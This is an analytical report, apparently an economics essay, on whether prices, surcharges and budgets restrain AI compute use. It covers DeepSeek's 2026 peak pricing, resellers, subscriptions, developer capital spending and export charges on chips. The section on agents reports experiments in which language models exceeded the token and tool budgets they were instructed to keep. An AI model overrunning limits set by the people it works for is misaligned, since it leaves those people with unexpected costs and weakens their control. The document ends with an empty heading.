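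Whether this switching defeats the policy depends on the policy's aim. If the aim is to keep people from relying on the most capable models, a buyer who moves to a weaker one has done what the government wanted. If the aim is to protect jobs, the weaker model may replace the same workers for less money. If the aim is to prevent misuse, a surcharge could make things worse by encouraging people to run models on their own hardware, where no provider can see what they are doing or cut them off.

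## What happened when AI providers changed their prices, and what buyers know about their bills

In August 2026, DeepSeek introduced pricing similar to a time-of-use electricity tariff. The output price of its V4-Pro model more than doubled in quiet hours and rose to about four and a half times its old level in busy ones. Hourly usage figures from before and after the change should show a lot about how buyers respond to prices, but nobody seems to have published them. Other price changes in 2026 provide a few rough measurements. Many buyers would struggle to respond precisely to a price change, because they learn a job's cost only after the model finishes it, or pay a flat rate that hides the price.

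### DeepSeek's peak prices

DeepSeek first varied its prices by the hour in February 2025, when daytime demand was straining its servers. Chen reports in *AI by night* that it cut prices by 75% for its R1 model and 50% for V3 between 12:30 and 8:30 a.m. China time, and that nobody paid more than before. The News International's *Chinese AI DeepSeek cuts off-peak pricing for developers by up to 75%* notes that this period included daytime hours in Europe and the United States, so some foreign customers got the discount without rescheduling any work. Blockchain News' *DeepSeek AI Pricing Changes* (2025) reported that DeepSeek ended the discounts that September.

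On 29 June 2026, DeepSeek told subscribers it planned a surcharge that would double the price of its V4 models from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time, according to *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026). A million tokens of V4-Pro output would cost 12 yuan in those hours instead of 6. DeepSeek said it wanted to distribute its resources better and make the service more stable.

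By early August, DeepSeek had put this plan on hold and released a cheap new version of its smaller model, V4-Flash. Semafor's *DeepSeek releases cheaper new AI model as China's price war intensifies* (2026) took this as a sign that DeepSeek was competing for market share. TechCentral.ie's *DeepSeek announces steep price increase due to rising demand* (2026) reported that use of the new model grew very quickly and that within days DeepSeek warned customers of a steep price increase.

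DeepSeek's price increase took effect at midnight on 17 August, Beijing time. V4-Pro output went from $0.87 per million tokens to $3.96 in peak hours and $1.98 at other times, according to *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026). DeepSeek said it raised prices "to allocate resources more reasonably". The largest rise was for cached input, which is text the model processed in an earlier request. Its peak price rose 1,100%, from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan per million tokens, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026).

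| | February 2025 | June 2026 plan | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in busy hours, compared with before | Unchanged | +100% | +355% |
| Price in quiet hours, compared with before | −75% (R1), −50% (V3) | Unchanged | +128% |
| Busy price divided by quiet price | 4 (R1), 2 (V3) | 2 | 2 |

*The 2026 columns show V4-Pro output.*

All three schemes gave customers a reason to work at quieter times, but only the last made every hour more expensive.

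The peak hours follow the Chinese office day, with a gap for lunch. From Sunday 23 August, DeepSeek charged off-peak rates all weekend, which reduced the peak from 49 hours a week to 35. The Standard says the change was meant to give customers more flexibility and balance the load on DeepSeek's computers. *Le prix de votre IA dépend maintenant de l'heure qu'il est* (Journal du Net, 2026) notes that the peak splits the French working day in two. *The Token Price Became a Timetable* (paddo, 2026) points out that the North American working day is entirely off-peak. An American firm therefore had no reason to reschedule anything, although it paid more than twice as much as before.

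DeepSeek charges for use and also limits each account to 500 simultaneous requests to V4-Pro and 2,500 to V4-Flash, according to its rate card, *Models & Pricing*. APIYI (2026), a company that resells access to DeepSeek's models, says that requests over the limit fail and that customers can apply for a higher limit at no extra charge. The company concludes that hardware and approvals ration capacity more than price does.

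### Measuring how much work moved

To see whether customers moved work, a researcher could divide the tokens used in peak hours by the tokens used in off-peak hours. If R is that ratio, a simple formula for the response is:

R = R₀ × (peak price/off-peak price)^(−s)

Here R₀ is the ratio when all hours cost the same, and s measures how readily customers move work. DeepSeek's peak price is twice its off-peak price, so R = R₀ × 2^(−s). The last column below assumes that peak hours carried 40% of all tokens before the change.

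| s | Fall in the ratio of peak to off-peak use | Peak hours' share of tokens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |

DeepSeek's hourly records would make this easy to calculate, but they don't appear to be public. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Is Earning Agentic Token Share* (2026) reports that DeepSeek roughly doubled its share of the marketplace's tokens in six months. Those shares are weekly, so they don't show what time of day customers used the tokens.

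The ratio cancels out anything that changes use by the same percentage at every hour. This helps because DeepSeek announced the new prices together with a new version of V4-Pro that was better at agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself. The price rise would reduce total use, and the better model would increase it. The June plan would have been a somewhat cleaner test because it kept the off-peak price unchanged, although DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) reported that that plan would also come with a new version.

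A change in who the customers are could still distort the ratio. V4-Pro is an open-weight model, so Chinese firms that work in peak hours could buy it from another host. If a fifth of peak use went to other hosts and off-peak use stayed the same, s would appear to be 0.32 even though nobody had moved work to the evening.

The day after DeepSeek's price increase, OpenAI began a month-long 50% discount on its GPT-5.6 Sol model that applied only on OpenRouter and one other marketplace, according to paddo. That discount could also explain part of any fall in DeepSeek's share of OpenRouter's tokens that month.

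The Chinese calendar offers a better test. China moves some working days to weekends to make up for long public holidays. DoNews' *DeepSeek调整API峰谷计费规则* (2026), an automatically generated news item, reports that DeepSeek charged off-peak rates throughout two of these days, 20 September and 10 October, so offices were open but there was no peak price. If customers used more tokens between 9 a.m. and noon on those days than on ordinary working days, they were probably responding to the price. But two days are a very small sample, and DeepSeek announced the first only a day ahead.

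Even a large shift in when customers use the model wouldn't limit AI in the sense that matters to a government, because they would do the same work on the same model later in the day, and DeepSeek could sell the daytime capacity to someone else. The higher price at all hours could reduce use, but nobody has separated that effect from the others.

A better model also offset much of the increase within four weeks. On 10 September, DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash, which it said beat V4-Pro on performance, cost and speed. Output from the new model costs $1.20 per million tokens in peak hours and $0.60 at other times, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026). The off-peak price is below the $0.87 V4-Pro cost before August. V4-Pro still did better on some tests of knowledge, so the new model didn't fully replace it. Yotta Labs says DeepSeek dropped a plan to send all V4-Pro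 requests to the new model and kept V4-Pro on sale at its August prices.

### Other price changes in 2026

Like DeepSeek, other Chinese companies raised prices. The average output price across eight Chinese providers rose by 80% between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, according to a Morgan Stanley report cited by The Standard. Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, raised its prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, while the number of requests it handled rose by 400%, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek to Raise Prices as OpenAI Offers Latest Cut Amid Industry Shift*.

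Dividing the log change in quantity by the log change in price gives Zhipu an elasticity of +2.7, which would mean that higher prices make customers buy more. More likely, demand was growing fast for other reasons, and Zhipu raised its prices because it was short of compute. The same problem would affect any estimate from DeepSeek's total sales.

OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, after which use rose about 14-fold and revenue rose 34%, according to figures from the investment bank TD Cowen quoted by paddo. These figures are inconsistent, because 14 times as many tokens at a fifth of the price would raise revenue by about 180%. The use and revenue figures may cover different periods, or customers may have bought more of the cheaper kinds of token.

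The rise in use implies an elasticity of −1.6, and the rise in revenue implies −1.2. The second figure is close to the −1.11 estimated for individual hosts on OpenRouter. Some of the new use probably shifted from OpenAI's other models and from rivals, so total use would have risen by less.

### Discounts for waiting

Some providers give discounts for work that can wait, and these don't require a timetable of peak hours. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists three output prices for the same model: $3.96 per million tokens for an immediate answer, $2.97 for a slower service and $1.98 for an answer within 24 hours. The lowest price equals DeepSeek's off-peak rate, but customers don't have to know when the peak is. They say how long they can wait, and Doubleword can choose when to run the work.

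A batch discount resembles direct load control. The provider can rely on it more than on a timetable, which customers may ignore on a busy day, because a customer who accepts a 24-hour deadline has already let the provider decide when to run the work. Households in the electricity trials also responded far more when a device adjusted their use for them. But a batch discount attracts only work whose owner knows in advance that it isn't urgent, and agents often need each answer before they can take the next step.

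### Company budgets

In the spring of 2026, some large companies encouraged employees to use as many tokens as possible. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested that an engineer earning $500,000 should use $250,000 worth of tokens a year. Companies became less enthusiastic once the bills arrived. Roytburg reports that Amazon and Meta scrapped their internal leaderboards of token use in May, and that Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

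A token price may matter little to the person who uses the tokens, as the leaderboards show. An employee who earned praise for heavy use and never saw a bill had no reason to use fewer tokens, whatever the price. A surcharge would affect such employees only after the finance department saw it and changed the rules. When finance departments did this in 2026, they often just changed the default model. As in Sacramento's electricity trial, a default affects many people who would never have chosen the cheaper option.

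Ramp's data allow a rough check on whether such measures reduced use. The top 1% of spenders, who pay about $7,200 per employee per month for AI, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. But between 1 August and early September, the average price that businesses paid per token fell by 22% at Anthropic and 38% at OpenAI. If the top spenders' prices fell by similar amounts, their tokens per employee rose by roughly 15% to 45%. The budgets appear to have limited spending but not use. Prices fell partly because firms switched to cheaper models, so the extra tokens may have come from weaker models.

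### Resellers that hide the timetable

Many firms buy DeepSeek's models through a reseller, which has to decide how to handle a price that changes during the day. APIYI, one such reseller, describes three options. A reseller could charge different prices at different hours, which makes customers' bills harder to predict. It could charge the off-peak rate all day and lose money in the busiest hours. Or it could charge the peak rate all day, as APIYI does.

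APIYI gives two reasons. Its billing system can't handle prices that vary by the hour, and it sends requests to more expensive suppliers when DeepSeek has no spare capacity. It says it makes no profit on the difference. Its customers faced the full price increase but had no incentive to move work to other hours. APIYI tells them that rescheduling won't save them money and suggests shorter answers, more caching and smaller models instead.

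Resellers like this would weaken the response that DeepSeek sees. Suppose half of all tokens pass through flat-rate resellers, and the customers who buy directly have an s of 0.5. If peak hours started with 40% of tokens in both groups and total use stayed the same, the overall ratio of peak to off-peak use would fall by about 16%, instead of the 29% expected if all customers bought directly, so DeepSeek would measure an s of about 0.25.

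Flat-rate hosts can also limit the peak price. Yotta Labs sells V4-Pro output for $2.97 per million tokens at all hours. A firm that bought from DeepSeek in quiet hours and from Yotta Labs in busy ones would pay 50% more at the peak instead of 100% more. A firm that wanted only one supplier would pay less at Yotta Labs if more than half of its tokens fell in peak hours, assuming it paid only for output. DeepSeek's peak demand would then fall, partly because customers had taken the same work elsewhere.

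Other resellers passed on the increase even to customers who had already paid. CloudBase said in its *Notice on DeepSeek-V4 Series Model Price Adjustment* (2026) that it would apply the new rates to the unused part of existing prepaid orders from 17 August, and that customers who objected could apply for a refund before then. Most taxes would take longer to reach buyers. A tax on annual contracts, for example, might not affect some buyers until they renewed.

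Software such as LiteLLM, which firms use to manage requests to different models, can restore some of the lost information by tracking off-peak prices. It prices each request based on when the request finishes, which firms often can't control even though they can choose when it starts. If an agent starts a request ten minutes before the peak and finishes it five minutes after the peak begins, LiteLLM applies the higher rate to the whole request.

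### Subscriptions and usage limits

A customer with a flat subscription pays nothing extra for another request until they reach a limit. *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026) describes research by Alex Smolin and colleagues on why providers sell AI this way. A provider can't see how much a task is worth to each customer, so it offers a menu of token budgets, and customers reveal their demand by choosing one. Anthropic's plans, for example, run from $20 to $200 a month and differ mainly in how much compute the customer can use.

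The effect of a surcharge depends heavily on the type of plan. Suppose a government adds 20% to the price of tokens and providers pass all of it on:

| How the buyer pays | What changes | Reason to use less |
|---|---|---|
| By the token | Every token costs 20% more | Immediate |
| Prepaid credits | The same money buys 17% fewer tokens | Only for buyers who would have run out |
| $20 subscription with a limit | The fee rises to $24 | None, unless the buyer cancels or the provider lowers the limit |

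Price changes often don't reach subscribers. In August 2026, OpenAI cut the output price of Sol from $30 to $20 per million tokens for customers who pay as they go, but paddo notes that Plus, Pro and Business subscribers got nothing from the cut. A provider could also raise its price per token without changing its subscriptions.

Usage limits restrain heavy users and can also steer people between models. A request to Opus, one of Anthropic's more capable models, may use up a subscriber's allowance several times faster than a request to the cheaper Sonnet. For subscribers near the limit, this works like a small charge for using the more capable model, except that they lose requests instead of money, while other subscribers are unaffected. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, lets customers go over their monthly allowance at a fixed price per request, so the price of the next request jumps from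 zero to that amount when the allowance runs out. If customers behave like the Californian households that responded to the average price of electricity, many won't notice the jump until the bill arrives.

Some providers are moving business customers from subscriptions to metered billing. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic switched some customers to paying by the token, which pushed Amazon to look for cheaper options. That fits the theory, since each extra token now cost money, but one company's search for cheaper options doesn't show how much less AI it used.

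### Why buyers learn the cost afterwards

Under metered pricing, a firm can see the price but can't easily predict its bill, because it knows how much text it sends to a model, while much of the cost depends on how much text the model produces. In *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025) tested how much a trivial change in a request can alter the length of the answer.

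Alavi and colleagues took 20,000 English requests that people had sent to ChatGPT and had GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, label each one polite or not. The model then rewrote each request in the opposite tone, for example by adding or removing "could you please". To keep everything else the same, they discarded pairs whose lengths differed by more than five tokens, which left 15,961 pairs. They then sent both versions of each request to GPT-4 Turbo and counted the tokens in each reply.

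Polite requests got answers about 14 tokens (3%) shorter, after allowing for the length of the request. In a separate test, 401 people rated answers to 20 of the pairs, and their ratings showed no significant difference in quality. A firm could therefore pay slightly more because its staff write brusque requests, and it is unlikely to budget for this.

The variation in length between answers is much larger than the effect of politeness. Answers averaged about 490 tokens, with a standard deviation of about 292. Politeness and the length of the request together explained less than 1% of this variation. Adding the type of task, such as summarising or editing, raised the figure to only about 10%. The task categories were crude, and a firm that knows its own work could probably explain more of the variation.

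Asking for a particular length helps somewhat. When Alavi and colleagues requested answers of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 tokens to the question "What is earthing?", they got 118, 152, 211, 237 and 306. A firm can also set a maximum, but the model will stop there even mid-sentence.

Alavi and colleagues conclude that costs are unpredictable and outside a firm's control. This is true of one request but overstated for many similar ones, because long and short answers largely cancel out. If the lengths are independent, the uncertainty in the total is about 60% for one request, 6% for 100 and 0.6% for 10,000. A firm that answers 10,000 customer questions a day should be able to forecast tomorrow's bill quite well. Averaging doesn't help it forecast a change in the kind or amount of work, which is presumably why Tinder spent at ten times the rate it expected.

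### Agents, caches and hidden reasoning

Agents are harder to budget for because each step usually sends the model everything that came before. If each round adds D tokens, an agent that runs for N rounds resends

D × N(N − 1)/2

tokens of old text. With 5,000 new tokens per round, 20 rounds resend 950,000 tokens and 40 rounds resend 3.9 million. Doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples the repeated text.

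The price of that text depends on whether the provider still has it in its cache, a store of earlier work that saves the model from processing the text again. DeepSeek's peak price for V4-Pro input is $0.044 per million tokens if the text is in the cache and $1.32 if it isn't. Suppose 4,000 of the new tokens in each round are input and 1,000 are output:

| Repeated text | Cost of 20 rounds | Cost of 40 rounds |
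|---|---|---|
| Always in the cache | $0.23 | $0.54 |
| Never in the cache | $1.44 | $5.52 |

The same job could therefore cost between 23 cents and $5.52, depending on how many steps the agent takes and how well the cache works. Moving it to off-peak hours would only halve the cost, so a sensible firm would improve its caching before rescheduling jobs. A 20% surcharge would be hard to notice among differences this large.

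The discount for cached text reflects a real difference in cost, not just marketing. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a small model on a laptop's graphics chip. With about 65,000 tokens of earlier text, a request took 0.2 seconds with the cache and 48 seconds without it, and the request without the cache cost 237 times as much. The figures would be different in a data centre.

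Lu and colleagues also simulated a tariff under which old text becomes cheaper the longer it stays in the conversation. It cut the 99th-percentile session charge by 31% to 42%, while the median session cost more. This tariff would make budgeting easier, but it would work against a government trying to limit AI use, because it would lower charges for the longest sessions, which use the most compute.

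Checking a bill is a separate problem from predicting it. A customer can count the words it sent and received, but many models also produce reasoning tokens that the customer pays for and never sees. It has to trust the provider's count of those tokens, as a household would if its electricity meter were inside the power station. It may also be unable to confirm a cache failure that appears on its bill.

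Research suggests a trade-off between making charges fair and making them easy to check. Lu and colleagues wanted to charge for stored text according to how much it helped the answer, but only someone who could inspect the content could verify that charge. A rule based on the text's position in the conversation is easy to check but a poor guide to the text's usefulness. Across 100 legal contracts, their checkable rule charged a median of 18.8 times as much for stored text as a rule that charged only for the passage containing the answer. Charging only for that passage might not have covered the provider's costs.

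Roytburg reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said she would like to stop counting tokens and have business customers pay only for completed work. Buyers would then know the price of a job before they ordered it, and the provider would pay for the extra rounds if an agent took 40 instead of 20. A tax on tokens would fall on the provider, which decides how long its models reason and has the data and engineers to reduce the number of tokens they use. Customers would notice the tax only if the price of a finished job went up.

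## Developers, governments and users whom prices do not restrain

Businesses that buy AI by the token can move to a cheaper model when their bills grow. The companies that build data centres and train frontier models cannot switch so easily, and in 2026 most of them increased their budgets as costs rose. This doesn't prove that they ignore price, because their demand for compute was also growing quickly. Other buyers barely face the price, because either a government decides what they may buy or somebody else pays the bill.

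### Budgets that rose with costs

Capital spending is what a company spends on lasting equipment and buildings, such as chips and data centres. Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expected their capital spending to exceed $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 amount. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, also counts SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, and gives a total of up to $828 billion.

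Part of the increase paid for higher prices. In July, Amazon raised its plan for the year by about $20 billion to $220 billion and attributed the rise to the cost of memory, according to Chen (2026), in *Amazon lifts 2026 capex to US$220 billion*. If the old plan was $200 billion and prices went up by 10% on average, Amazon's budget should have changed as follows:

| Elasticity | New budget | Equipment bought |
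|---|---|---|
| 0 | $220 billion | The same |
| −0.5 | $210 billion | 5% less |
| −1 | $200 billion | 9% less |
| −1.5 | $191 billion | 13% less |

Amazon's announcement fits the first row. In the simple contest between developers described earlier, the elasticity is −1, so Amazon would have kept its budget at $200 billion and bought less equipment. But if Amazon also wanted 10% more equipment for some other reason, an elasticity of −1 would also give a budget of $220 billion. Amazon had also presumably ordered much of the year's equipment by July, which left it little room to respond.

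Microsoft told investors in April that it would spend about $190 billion in 2026, of which about $25 billion was due to higher component prices. At the earlier prices, the same equipment would have cost about $165 billion, so the increase added about 15%. Microsoft still expected to be short of capacity until at least the end of the year.

Microsoft then lowered its capital spending forecast twice, to $175 billion in July and $170 billion in October, for reasons other than higher component prices. In July, it extended the expected useful life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years, which under accounting rules moved some future leases into a category not counted as capital spending. The company said its plans were otherwise unchanged. The October cut came after some contracts for computing from other suppliers slipped into 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026).

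In July, Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its capital spending forecast to $195–205 billion and expected another significant increase in 2027. It said compute was still scarce and demand was outpacing investment (Tu, 2026, *Google raises capex outlook as compute demand stays tight, boosting Foxconn*). Alphabet was also renting capacity from other companies, including SpaceX, to serve large customers. Its managers accepted that this was expensive in the short term but expected a good long-term return, according to Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript and summary of the company's call with analysts.

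### Growing demand can hide a response to price

Buyers who respond normally to price can still buy more every year, as developers competing for a growing prize do in the contest model. If spending by the four large companies has nearly tripled in two years and higher prices account for 15% of the total, they are buying roughly 2.5 times as much. To prevent that growth, the price would have had to rise 2.5-fold at an elasticity of −1, or more than sixfold at −0.5. The actual increase of 10% to 15% was far too small at either elasticity.

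A surcharge would still hold back developers whose demand is growing, but it would only raise money from those who are insensitive to price. The statements by Microsoft and Alphabet are good evidence that demand is growing. The evidence that developers are insensitive to price is weaker, and most of it comes from plans that the companies could hardly have changed within the year.

When customers want more chips than suppliers can deliver at the going price, a small surcharge may shorten the queue without reducing purchases. If suppliers can deliver 100 units and buyers want 120, then at an elasticity of −1 the price can rise by 20% before buyers want fewer than 100. A tax below 20% would therefore leave the amount of compute unchanged, at least until suppliers could build more.

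A shortage also doesn't reduce all work equally. Alphabet's managers said the company's own AI chips go first to frontier AI development, then to Search, YouTube and cloud customers. If a developer with similar priorities devoted 40% of its compute to frontier research and a tax reduced its total compute by 20%, research might lose nothing while everything else lost a third. Microsoft describes a more balanced approach, dividing new capacity among cloud customers, its own products, research and the replacement of old servers. A government worried about frontier models would achieve much less with a general compute tax at a company that works like Alphabet.

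### The fear of building too little

Like power companies, AI companies have to decide how much capacity to build before they know how much they will need. In October, Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, defended a plan to spend even more in 2027 by saying, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*).

Economists have a standard way to analyse such a decision, called the newsvendor problem after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. If a unit of capacity costs c and is worth v when somebody needs it, the company should keep building until the chance that the next unit will sit idle reaches

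1 − c/v

When v is much larger than c, the company should build so much capacity that it will probably have some left over, so a higher price makes little difference. The table assumes that demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 150 units and that capacity costs 1 per unit before a surcharge.

| Value of a unit when needed | Capacity with no surcharge | Capacity with a 50% surcharge | Change |
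|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 83 | 50 | −40% |
| 3 | 117 | 100 | −14% |
| 10 | 140 | 135 | −4% |

Executives who believe that AI will transform the economy are in effect using a high v. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that the company committed $100 billion or $200 billion to AI infrastructure before anybody could tell him it would work. *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work* (Dina, 2026) reports that his chief AI officer told him it was not clear at all. Meta's finance chief kept warning that failure would be enormously expensive. By July, Zuckerberg was telling staff that progress on AI agents had not accelerated as he had expected, but Meta still planned to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion in 2026, up from $72 billion in 2025.

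The same reasoning implies that developers could suddenly become sensitive to price. If they lost confidence and v fell from 10 to 1.5, capacity would drop from 140 to 83 even without a surcharge, and a 50% surcharge would have ten times the percentage effect it had before. Executives' public statements are imperfect evidence of what they believe, because they have to justify the spending to shareholders. Porat, for example, argues that strong demand makes it illogical to expect poor returns, but customers may want a great deal of compute at today's price and still not pay enough to cover the cost of building it.

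### Anthropic's expensive short-term compute

Anthropic, which rents most of its compute, is a more direct example of how a developer responds to higher prices. Its November 2026 filing for a public share offering shows an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, the company blamed the loss mainly on compute bought under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long-term ones.

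That explanation needs some qualification, because the quarter also included $2 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

The company's adjusted profit margin, which excludes the donations and share-based pay, is a better guide to the cost of compute. It fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of short-term compute. On revenue of $17 billion, those four percentage points are worth about $680 million, or around 7% of the nearly $10 billion the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the quarter. This may overstate the extra cost, because price cuts and customer discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million.

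Anthropic paid a surcharge of about 7% on its total compute bill and kept buying. It had good reason to, since its quarterly revenue had grown by $5.4 billion and serving more customers takes more chips. The filing can't show what the company would have done if its whole bill had doubled.

Anthropic did respond to the price in another way. It has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Much of this is for its own dedicated data centres, which it expects will let it replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. A household facing a high evening price might similarly buy a more efficient air conditioner, but it would then use less electricity, whereas Anthropic will have much more compute. A surcharge on short-term rentals alone would probably strengthen the incentive to build data centres.

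### Limits set by lenders and shareholders

Even determined buyers can run out of money. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total, all except Microsoft, had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning that their capital spending exceeded the cash their businesses brought in. Alphabet's free cash flow had already turned negative in the second quarter, for the first time in its more than 20 years as a public company, and Meta's had fallen by 91%.

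Lenders have become more cautious as well. Mills (2026), in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*, reports that companies worldwide issued $23 billion of AI-related debt in September, down from $113 billion in June. JPMorgan was also tightening its lending, and yields on the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose above 15%. Together, these signs are stronger evidence of caution than one weak month of debt issuance alone.

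A higher interest rate works rather like a tax on chips. If a company borrows to buy a chip and repays in equal installments over five years, raising the rate from 8% to 15% increases each payment by 19%. If the bank refuses to lend at any interest rate, the effect is closer to a cap.

Financial limits could also make a surcharge much more effective. A company with a fixed budget has an elasticity of −1, however badly it wants more compute. During a boom, a developer would pay a 20% tax without buying less, but once it had borrowed all it could, the same tax could cut its purchases by 17%.

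These limits affect some companies much sooner than others. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, while Firmus, a smaller company that rents out AI chips, shelved its plan to go public. Mills cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that more than 80% of such cloud providers will stop operating independently by 2030. If larger companies bought these providers' data centres cheaply, the chips would stay in use, and the limits would change who owns the compute more than the total amount.

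### The American charge on chips for China

The United States has put a price on compute for foreign policy reasons. In August 2025, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China. Nvidia's chip was the H20, which it had weakened to comply with earlier export rules. Nvidia would have had to raise the H20's price by 18% to keep the same income per chip.

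Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the United States began to require licences for them. In the quarter that ended in October, after the 15% arrangement, it sold about $50 million. An 18% price rise could explain that 99% fall only if the elasticity were about −28, far outside any estimate for compute. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. Chinese officials had questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

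In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved customers in China if the United States received a higher charge of 25%. The rules that followed in January 2026 required licences and independent testing, and limited sales to China to half the volume sold in the United States. In February, Nvidia reported that it had not yet earned anything from these sales and did not know whether China would let the chips in. Under both arrangements, the two governments' decisions mattered far more than the charge.

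Some Chinese buyers also paid extra to get around the restrictions. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls. Racks of one of the most advanced chips, the B200, sold for about 50% more in China than in the United States.

A ban with a black market acts like a tax whose proceeds go to smugglers. The premium that buyers pay over the legal price gives a rough idea of how tight the ban is. If the elasticity of demand is −1, a 50% higher price reduces purchases by a third, but if it is −0.5, they fall by only 18%. A premium of 50% would then suggest that many chips were getting past the ban, or that buyers had good alternatives, such as Chinese chips or rented compute in other countries. But the market for smuggled chips is small and secretive, and the chips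 come without the maker's support, so the full cost to the buyer is higher than the premium suggests.

Buyers would pay less for a legal chip with a 25% charge than for an illegal one at a 50% premium. A government that replaced its ban with such a charge should therefore expect sales to rise, unless the buyers' government intervened.

### Users who never see the bill

A surcharge on AI access has no direct effect on someone who uses a stolen account, because the thief doesn't pay the bill. In *LLMjacking* (2024), the security company Sysdig reported that attackers had used stolen cloud credentials to reach language models, and estimated that a victim could owe more than $46,000 for a single day of such use.

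A tax could even encourage account theft, because stolen accounts become more valuable as legitimate access becomes more expensive. It would also make the victim's bill grow faster, which might help the victim notice sooner. A spending limit on the account would work better, because it stops the thief at a fixed amount even if the owner hasn't noticed the theft.

Organised groups that pay for their own access may also value it far above any list price. In a threat report of August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding tool to try to extort money from at least 17 organisations, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. At the time, the company's most expensive plan for individuals cost $200 a month. Even at ten times that price, one payment of $500,000 would cover the plan for more than 20 years. A group that works for a government may not need to make money at all.

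Whether a surcharge would deter harmful or harmless use first depends on how much each kind of user gains from a request. Suppose that 1 token in 1,000 goes to serious crime, that criminals don't respond to price, and that everyone else's demand has a price elasticity of −0.5. A 100% surcharge would cut harmless use by 29% and leave criminal use unchanged, so the criminal share of all tokens would rise from 0.10% to 0.14%. People with the least money or the least pressing needs, such as students and hobbyists, would leave first.

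A surcharge can, however, stop abuse that earns very little per message. A spammer might earn 10 cents from every thousand messages and pay 8 cents for the tokens to write them. A 50% surcharge would raise that cost to 12 cents and make the spam unprofitable, while a company that gains a dollar from the same number of tokens would carry on. Surcharges are therefore better suited to bulk nuisances than to rare and serious attacks. But the spammer may be able to avoid the surcharge by writing the messages with a small open-weight model, without paying a provider.

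### Agents that overrun their budgets

AI agents also weaken the link between prices and spending decisions. An agent has no money of its own, so a higher price can affect its behaviour only if its instructions include a budget or software stops it when the money runs out. Experiments suggest that instructions alone are unreliable.

Han and colleagues (2024), in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, told language models how many tokens they could use to reason through a problem. In one example, a model used 258 tokens with no budget, 86 when asked to use fewer than 50, and 157 when asked to use fewer than 10. The first budget cut token use by two-thirds, although the model exceeded it by more than 70%. The stricter budget cut token use less, and the model used over 15 times the amount allowed.

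That experiment dealt with single answers, whereas Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, studied agents that search the web under a limit on searches and page visits. Raising the limit alone soon stopped improving results, because the agents had little sense of how much of their budget remained and used it poorly. When the researchers kept the agents informed of their remaining budget, the agents reached similar accuracy with about 40% fewer searches and about 31% lower cost.

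The running statement resembles the displays in Connecticut, which helped households respond to a price they otherwise mostly ignored. Both experiments used models that are now old, and newer models may follow budgets more closely. A firm that can't risk an agent overspending can set a spending limit in software. Like prepaid credits, the limit covers fewer tokens once a tax raises the price, whether or not the agent takes its budget into account. Because the limit may stop work half-finished, firms might raise it after a tax and undo some of the tax's effect.

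When an agent uses more compute than expected, who pays depends on the contract. Until June 2026, for example, customers of Microsoft's GitHub Copilot paid mostly by subscription, and Microsoft said in April that growing use of Copilot was reducing its profit margins. In June, it began to charge for use. After that, margins improved, and Microsoft reported in July that customers had spent more on usage than it expected. Copilot's revenue rose by over 60% from the previous quarter.

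Revenue from usage would rise even if customers used Copilot less, because Microsoft was now charging for work that the subscriptions used to cover. Higher revenue therefore doesn't show that customers were indifferent to the price. If a customer had been using $100 of compute on a $40 subscription and cut its use to $70 when it had to pay in full, Microsoft's revenue from that customer would still rise by 75%. Measuring how much the price restrained use would require token or request counts from the same customers before and after June.

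### Restraint by approval or decision

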